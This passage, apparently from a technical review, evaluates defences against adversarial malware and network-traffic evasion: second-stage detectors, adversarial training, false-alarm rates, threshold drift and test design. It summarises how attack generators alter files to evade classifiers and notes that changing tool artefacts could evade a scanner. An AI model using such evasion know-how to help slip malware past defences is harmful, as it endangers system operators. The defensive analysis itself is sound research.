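EXE-scanner, the most realistic second-stage detector for Windows files, doesn't use attributions to make decisions (Kozak, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024, *Updating Windows Malware Detectors*). It checks only files that the base classifier has labelled benign and blocks those it classifies as adversarial.

They trained it on legitimate software and altered malware from seven attack generators. These generators edit real files and are designed to preserve their function. Some rewrite parts of the file header, others fill unused space or append data, and GAMMA inserts content copied from legitimate programs. In its developers' tests, GAMMA evaded a tree-based EMBER classifier 69% of the time. Another tool, MAB-Malware, evaded such a classifier in over 74% of cases and commercial antivirus products in up to 48%.

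The tools aim to preserve a file's function but don't guarantee it. When altered files were run in an isolated environment, the edits made by a third tool, AMG, preserved behaviour better than earlier versions of the same edits. Some files from the earlier tools therefore probably no longer worked. Flagging a broken file counts as a successful detection even though the attack would have failed anyway.

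The tools would also affect attribution profiles differently. MAB-Malware removes unnecessary edits once it has evaded the classifier, so it leaves fewer useless changes than the attacks that Amich and Eshete studied. Another tool can compress the whole program. This may remove the features that made the program look malicious, so a detector that looks for cancellation could miss it.

Some of the header edits target MalConv, a neural network that takes the first two megabytes of a file as raw bytes. An attribution vector for MalConv would have around two million values, one per byte. An attack that rewrites 58 bytes of the header might stand out in such a vector, but it would barely change a byte histogram. Results on EMBER features therefore don't apply to classifiers that use raw bytes.

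Kozak and colleagues applied SHAP only afterwards, to explain how the scanner recognises altered files. It pointed to easily spotted artefacts that the attack tools leave behind. This suggests that detecting these tools may not require attributions, since another model can learn to recognise the artefacts without them. It also suggests that an attacker could evade the scanner by writing a tool that leaves different artefacts.

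The training set contains no unaltered malware, because the base classifier should already have caught it. Leaving it out keeps the scanner small, since adding 26,531 such files made the model about 32% larger and its training 9.5% slower. But without unaltered malware in training, the scanner can learn to separate malicious from legitimate software instead of altered from unaltered files. This is a problem for anyone who wants to measure how visible the alterations are, though not for an operator who wants to block malware.

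### Adversarial training and other defences

The main alternative is adversarial training of the base classifier. *Evaluating Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Machine Learning Models* reports that it can be effective with samples from GAMMA. However, a retrained classifier may misclassify files that the old one got right, which Kozak and colleagues call regression. Malware that the old classifier detected can evade the new one, and legitimate software can start to cause false alarms.

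A second-stage detector leaves the base classifier unchanged, so all previously detected malware remains detected, but it can still flag legitimate software that used to pass. Kozak and colleagues report that EXE-scanner performed about as well as retrained classifiers and caused negligible regression, while adversarial training caused more. The gap widened at low false positive rates and when the test data were newer than the training data.

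A fair comparison between a two-stage system and a single hardened classifier should give both the same total false positive rate. If the base classifier flags 1% of legitimate files and the second-stage detector flags 1% of the remainder, the two together flag 1.99%. The defender should then either allow the single classifier 1.99% as well or raise the two-stage system's thresholds until its total rate falls to 1%. An attribution-based detector would need the same adjustment, and raising its threshold would lower its detection rate.

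A detector can also use the base classifier's uncertainty, flagging inputs whose scores are close to the threshold. Most of Lu and Thing's evasive Android vectors had benign scores of 0.9 or less, so a threshold on confidence might catch many of them. It would probably miss the vectors above 0.9, and their search produced enough of those to sample that range. Lu and Thing didn't measure how many ordinary benign apps have low scores, so the detector's false positive rate can't be estimated from their data.

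DeepTrust, another defence that doesn't use attributions, won the Android robustness competition at the SaTML conference in 2025. The win is evidence that it resisted the competition's attacks better than the other entries, but it doesn't show how DeepTrust compares with attribution-based detection. That comparison would require testing both on the same apps, against the same attacks and at the same false positive rate, and nobody appears to have published such a test.

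## False alarms on unusual benign inputs

A legitimate program can have the attribution profile of an evasive sample if it does something that malware also does. An app that backs up text messages, for example, needs permission to read them. In the earlier linear example, with its bias of −1.0, suppose the backup app has the two features weighted +2.0 and +1.2 and five common components weighted −0.7 each. Its score is 3.2 − 3.5 − 1.0 = −1.3, so the base classifier correctly labels it benign. The gross attribution is 6.7 and the net is −0.3, a ratio of about 22. The evasive app's ratio was 15, so any threshold on the ratio that catches the malware also flags the backup app.

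| App | Score | Gross | Net | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive app | −0.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Backup app with 4 common components | −0.6 | 6.0 | 0.4 | 15 |
| Backup app with 5 common components | −1.3 | 6.7 | −0.3 | 22 |
| Backup app with 6 common components | −2.0 | 7.4 | −1.0 | 7.4 |

With four common components, the backup app has the same ratio as the malware and almost the same score. With six, the ratio drops to 7.4, so a routine update could start or stop the false alarm. The full attribution vectors differ because the malware has a third suspicious feature (+0.8) that the backup app lacks. A detector could learn this difference from the full vector, but it could also learn it from the raw features.

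Real classifiers also give large positive weights to features of ordinary apps. In *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023) trained a linear support vector machine on Drebin features of Android apps, then retrained it with some apps from a later month. They compared the two classifiers' weights on Dnotua malware samples that the first had missed. The mean weight of googletagmanager.com, the address of a Google tracking and advertising service, rose from 0.69 to 41.65. Nearly two fifths of legitimate apps contain the same address. If the classifier labels such an app benign, negative contributions from other features probably offset the address, which is the pattern a cancellation test is meant to detect.

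Attributions can also prevent some false alarms. If a benign program is unusual only in features that the base classifier ignores, its attribution vector can look ordinary, whereas an autoencoder trained on raw features might flag it. Whether attributions cause more false alarms than they prevent depends on what makes benign inputs unusual.

### Kinds of benign outlier

Packed commercial software is a likely source of false alarms. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a short piece of code that restores the program when it runs. Software companies use packers to shrink files or hinder copying, and malware authors use them to hide code. In EMBER features, both kinds of packed file tend to have high entropy, few readable strings and few imports. If the base classifier still labels a packed commercial program benign, other features must have outweighed these traits.

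Administration tools have a similar problem because their purpose overlaps with malware's. A remote-support program may capture the screen, start processes on another machine and change system settings, so it imports many of the Windows functions that spyware does.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured the effect of an unfamiliar compiler on MalConv, a network that takes raw bytes as input. Canale trained MalConv on Windows malware and benign software but withheld 3,634 benign files built with Microsoft's compiler, including parts of Python, .NET and PowerShell. At a score threshold of 0.5, MalConv flagged 0.09% of benign files from familiar compilers and 29.9% of the withheld files. Even at a threshold of 0.999, it would have flagged 18% of the withheld files.

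A LightGBM classifier on EMBER features performed much better on the same files, with an AUC of 0.9996 compared with MalConv's 0.958. A program that is an outlier for one base classifier can therefore be ordinary for another. However, the experiment compared only base classifiers and doesn't show how the attributions of the withheld files changed.

Classifiers can learn similar shortcuts on other platforms. In Canale's Linux data, 61% of benign executables were position-independent, which means they can run from any memory address, compared with 0.85% of malware. A classifier that uses this property to recognise benign software is more likely to misclassify the 39% of benign executables that lack it. On macOS, 65% of the malware in the training period consisted of universal binaries, which contain code for two types of processor, but none of the benign packages did. A classifier trained on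 this data could therefore mistake a legitimate universal binary for malware.

In network traffic, rare protocols may cause the most false alarms. In Sharma and colleagues' clean flows, the features for IRC, IGMP and SSH ranked 38th, 36th and 32nd of 39 by SHAP value. Under PGD they rose to 20th, 19th and 22nd. An autoencoder trained on the clean flows would have had few examples of large attributions for these protocols, so an ordinary SSH session could produce a large reconstruction error if the base classifier gave SSH any weight. This is an inference from average values, since the paper doesn't report false positive rates by protocol.

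A harmless, newly installed device can combine a rare protocol with unfamiliar timing and packet sizes. Such unusual but harmless activity can be common. In Canale's results on authentication logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory, detectors that flagged unusual activity, such as a user's first login to a machine, raised 32,000 alerts a day. The logins of the security team playing the attackers looked like millions of legitimate first-time logins.

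Taking context into account, such as the time of day, can remove some of these false alarms. In Canale's simulated company network, nightly backups raised one kind of traffic to about 30 times its daytime level. Detectors that compared traffic volumes with the average for all hours raised ten false alarms, all during backups. Detectors that used the average for the same hour raised none and found more of the attacks. A second-stage detector could similarly compare a flow's attributions with those of earlier flows from the same type of device, but a new type of device would have no earlier flows to compare.

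### How many alerts are right

Even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms when evasive samples are rare. Suppose a second-stage detector checks 1,000,000 inputs, 100 of them evasive. It detects 99% of the evasive inputs and has a false positive rate of 0.45%, the rate from Sharma and colleagues' traffic experiment. It raises 99 correct alerts and about 4,500 false ones, so only about 2% of its alerts are correct.

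In general, if *p* is the share of inputs that are evasive, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

share of alerts that are right = *dp* / [*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)].

The table keeps the detection rate at 99% and changes the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | False alerts per million inputs | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45% | 4,500 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
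| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 91% |

For half the alerts to be correct, the false positive rate has to fall to about 0.01%, 45 times lower than the published figure. The operator would have to raise the threshold to achieve this, which would also lower the detection rate. ML-LOO's results on CIFAR-100, described earlier, show how steep that drop can be.

Sharma and colleagues report that 99.55% of their detector's FGSM alerts were right in a test where half the inputs were adversarial. In the example above, clean inputs outnumber evasive ones by almost 10,000 to 1, so a much smaller share of its alerts would be right, even though the detector would be just as accurate on each kind of flow.

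The figure of 100 evasive inputs per million is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. At a false positive rate of 0.45%, about 69% of alerts would be correct if there were 10,000 evasive inputs per million, but only about 0.2% would be correct if there were 10 per million. An operator can change *p* by choosing which inputs to check. For instance, email attachments from unknown senders probably include a larger share of evasive files than all the files on every computer.

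Canale's simulated network had 200 people and about 415,000 logged events a day. Simple rules that matched known suspicious events found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When false alarms were limited to 100 a day, the same rules found only 1% of the attacks. With ten times the people and traffic, the rules raised 65,000 false alarms a day without the limit.

### What a test set can establish

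Sharma and colleagues' detector raised 45 false alarms on 10,000 clean flows, so the 95% confidence interval for its false alarm rate is roughly 0.3% to 0.6%, or about 3,400 to 6,000 false alerts per million flows. This rules out a rate of 0.01% at the published threshold. The sample is too small to show whether the detector could reach 0.01% with a higher threshold, because at that rate 10,000 flows would produce only about one false alarm.

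Establishing such a low rate takes many more samples. If the true rate is 0.01%, the probability of no false alarms in *n* independent clean samples is 0.9999ⁿ. This falls below 5% at about 30,000 samples, so finding no false alarms in that many would support a claim that the rate is below 0.01%. With one false alarm, the same claim would require about 47,000.

A good detector could easily fail this test. If its true false-alarm rate were 0.005%, half the permitted rate, it would raise 1.5 false alarms on average in 30,000 samples and have only a 22% chance of raising none. The test should therefore use considerably more samples than the minimum.

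These calculations also assume that the samples are independent, but flows from the same device are not, and neither are versions of the same program. Canale's test set contained 69 malware files for LoongArch processors that were near-identical builds of one program. Each classifier gave all 69 files the same score, and he counts them as effectively one sample. Likewise, one backup program installed on 4,000 computers can cause 4,000 false alarms, but an analyst needs to investigate it only once.

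The overall false alarm rate can also be low even when the rate for outliers is very high. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 clean samples were benign outliers, and the detector flagged 30 of them and 15 of the other 9,900. The total is still 45, but the false alarm rate is 30% for the outliers and 0.15% for the rest. An organisation that used many such unusual programs would have far more false alarms than the published rate implies.

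### How thresholds age

A threshold that gives the intended false positive rate today may not do so in a few months, because legitimate software and traffic change. Canale measured this for a LightGBM malware classifier on BODMAS in a preprint dated November 2026. He trained the classifier on the first three months of data, set the threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%, and tested it on each later month. He also tested a version he retrained every month.

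| Month | False positive rate, original classifier | False positive rate, retrained monthly |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| January 2020 | 0.35% | 0.34% |
| February 2020 | 0.62% | 0.03% |
| May 2020 | 0.05% | 0.08% |
| July 2020 | 0.06% | 0.19% |
| September 2020 | 0.10% | 0.12% |

In February, the original classifier's false positive rate was six times the intended rate, and retraining lowered it to 0.03%. But retraining also lowered the share of malware detected that month from 98.6% to 95.9%. Retraining barely changed the false positive rate in January, and in the last three months shown, the retrained classifier had a higher rate than the original.

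Some of these differences are probably due to chance. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) lists 3,718 benign BODMAS files for November 2019, so that month's 0.05% rate is about two false alarms. The difference between that rate and May's 0.08% could be a single file. If February had a similar number of files, its 0.62% rate would be about 23 false alarms. About four would be expected at 0.1%, so February's increase is too large to be chance.

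The AUC was almost useless as a warning because it stayed at or above 0.9986 every month. Canale therefore recommends monitoring the number of alerts at a given threshold. This would be straightforward for a second-stage detector, because most alerts are false when evasive samples are rare. In the example with a million inputs, the detector flags 0.46% of all inputs, almost the same as its false positive rate. A sudden increase could also come from a new wave of evasive files, so someone would still have to examine a random sample of the alerts.

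This experiment concerns a base classifier, so it is only an analogy for a second-stage detector. Retraining the base classifier can also make a second-stage threshold outdated, and Chow and colleagues' results suggest how large the effect could be. When they retrained their classifier, the weight of the Google address rose 60-fold on the missed malware. In a linear classifier, if the weights were on the same scale, the address's attribution would also rise 60-fold in every legitimate app that contains it, even though the apps hadn't changed.

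Chow and colleagues also found evidence that legitimate software changes more slowly than malware. They trained a classifier on the first six months of a collection of Android apps from 2014 to 2018, with malware limited to the five largest families. For each later month, they trained a second classifier with half of that month's malware added, and a third with half of its malware and half of its legitimate apps added. The second and third classifiers performed about equally well on the other half of the month's apps, so data on new legitimate apps helped very little. Two malware families caused most of the first classifier's decline in performance.

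This result makes it less likely that ordinary apps will drift away from an old clean training set. It doesn't rule out false alarms on unusual legitimate apps, though, because Chow and colleagues measured overall performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware found with the share of alarms that are correct. Flagging one more legitimate app in every thousand would barely change the score, but it would add 1,000 false alarms per million legitimate apps.

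Bhusal and colleagues compared the intended and actual false positive rates of PASA and four other detectors on images. They measured the actual rates on new clean images because they considered these rates highly unlikely to match the intended ones exactly. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, PASA's rates were closest to the intended ones. On CIFAR-100, TWS had the lowest false positive rates, and PASA did better than MagNet and the test of attribution spread.

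The comparison is encouraging for PASA, but it doesn't cover network traffic or false positive rates below 1%. As in their other tests, Bhusal and colleagues used only clean images that the base classifier had classified correctly. The comparison still shows why detection rates at a nominal threshold can mislead. MagNet detected more attacks than PASA in some of the CIFAR-10 tests, but they attribute this partly to MagNet's false positive rate being higher than intended.

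### A test for benign outliers

Neither Sharma and colleagues nor Bhusal and colleagues report a separate false positive rate for benign outliers. Sharma and colleagues took their training and test flows from the same 15 files of a single testbed, so their test probably contained few, if any, devices that were missing from the training data. A more informative test would have six steps:

1. Train the base classifier and the second-stage detector on data from before a chosen date. Set the threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1% on separate clean samples from the same period, and don't change it afterwards.
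2. Collect packed legitimate programs, legitimate inputs from each later month, and programs, compilers or devices that the training data didn't include.
3. Run the base classifier on every input. Count the legitimate inputs it flags, and pass those it labels benign to the second-stage detector.
4. Report the second-stage detector's false positive rate and confidence interval for each group separately.
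5. Repeat the test with the same kind of detector trained on raw features, and with one that uses only the base classifier's score. Set each threshold for the same rate of 0.1%.
6. Measure the detection rate on comparable evasive samples, such as packed malware, at the same thresholds.

The last step is necessary because a detector could avoid false alarms on packed programs by never flagging anything packed. An attacker could then evade it just by packing the malware. For step 2, researchers could also pack ordinary programs themselves and compare each program's result before and after packing. Any difference would come from the packing, not from the type of software that companies choose to pack.

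Showing that a group's false-alarm rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent samples with no false alarms. That is feasible for compilers, since Canale withheld 3,634 files. For rarer kinds of outlier, a few hundred samples would still be useful. If a detector flagged 90 of 300 packed programs, the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate would be about 25% to 35%, and even the low end is far too high.

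Choosing the groups by hand could miss outliers that nobody thought of. Tools called drift detectors offer a way to find others. Yang, Lie and Papernot describe one called CADE, which compresses each feature vector with an autoencoder and measures its distance *d* from the centre of a class. It then compares *d* with the median distance *m* for training samples of that class:

anomaly score = |*d* − *m*| / (*c* × *m*),

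where *c* is a constant. CADE calculates the score for both the malicious and benign classes and uses the lower one, so a sample gets a high score only if it fits neither. Researchers could rank legitimate samples by this score and report the false positive rate for the top 1%. The ranking doesn't use attributions, so it wouldn't favour either version of the second-stage detector in an obvious way, though it might share some errors with an autoencoder trained on raw features.

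If the attribution version flagged many fewer benign outliers than the raw-feature version at the same detection rate, that would be a strong reason to compute attributions, even if their AUCs on ordinary data were equal. If it flagged more, the cancellation problem in the backup app would probably outweigh the benefit of ignoring irrelevant features.

### What an alert should trigger

The tolerable false positive rate depends on what happens after an alert. Automatic blocking requires the lowest rate, because each false alarm stops a legitimate program or connection. At a false positive rate of 0.45%, an operator would block about 4,500 legitimate inputs per million to stop 99 evasive ones.

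Canale compared automatic responses with human review in his simulated network, using alerts that a language model had already assessed. Automatic responses contained 17 attacks in a median time of 8.9 minutes, and 2 of their 16 actions a day affected harmless activity. Having a person review every alert contained 32 attacks, but it raised the median time to 28.7 minutes and the number of reviews from 6 to 76 a day. A second-stage detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.0014% to have the same share of wrong actions, one in eight, in the example with 100 evasive inputs per million.

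A false alarm does much less harm if the file is only sent to a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can run safely. The design that Canale tested allows for about 10% of new programs to go to a sandbox, so a second-stage detector that sent 0.46% would use a small part of that capacity. MalConv's rate of 29.9% on the unfamiliar compiler would require about three times that capacity. The user also has to wait for the result, and some malware stays inactive when it detects a sandbox. A network flow can't be run in a sandbox, but an operator could record the device's later traffic for closer inspection.

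Analysts can handle far fewer alerts. Canale uses a limit of ten false alarms a day, which is a rate of 0.001% for a million inputs a day. Yang, Lie and Papernot instead assume that analysts examine a fixed number of the most unusual samples, 500 in most of their experiments. That is 8% of the BODMAS files from November 2019, but it would be 0.05% of a million inputs.

Reviewing a fixed number of alerts keeps the work manageable, but it makes the order of the alerts important. If analysts picked 500 of the 4,600 alerts in the example at random, they would find about 11 of the 99 detected evasive samples. If they ranked the alerts by how unusual they are, they could find more or fewer. In the linear example, the backup app's ratio is higher than the malware's, so a few hundred apps like it could fill the list before the analysts reached any malware.

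A language model could filter the alerts first. In Canale's tests, language models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also removed every alert for 31% to 44% of the detected attacks. If the same percentages applied to the example, about 450 false alerts and 55 to 68 correct ones would remain, and the share of correct alerts would rise from 2% to between 11% and 13%.

An operator can also combine an alert with other evidence, such as an unusual login on the same computer. One of Canale's methods divides a signal's score by 1 + *r*/10, where *r* is the number of times its rule fires per day. A second-stage detector that raised 4,600 alerts a day would have its scores divided by 461, so its alerts would have almost no influence. The operator would have to reduce false alarms before combining the evidence could help.

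Exceptions for known programs and devices may be the most practical way to reduce false alarms, since the same benign outliers tend to cause them repeatedly. In Canale's simulation, one set of rules raised 4,310 false alarms a day. Adding exceptions for people, devices and services that had set off a rule during normal activity cut that number to 62, but also reduced the share of attacks found from 69% to 60%. For the backup app, an exception should apply only to the exact version that an analyst has checked, because an exception based on the app's name would also cover a copy with malicious code added by an attacker.
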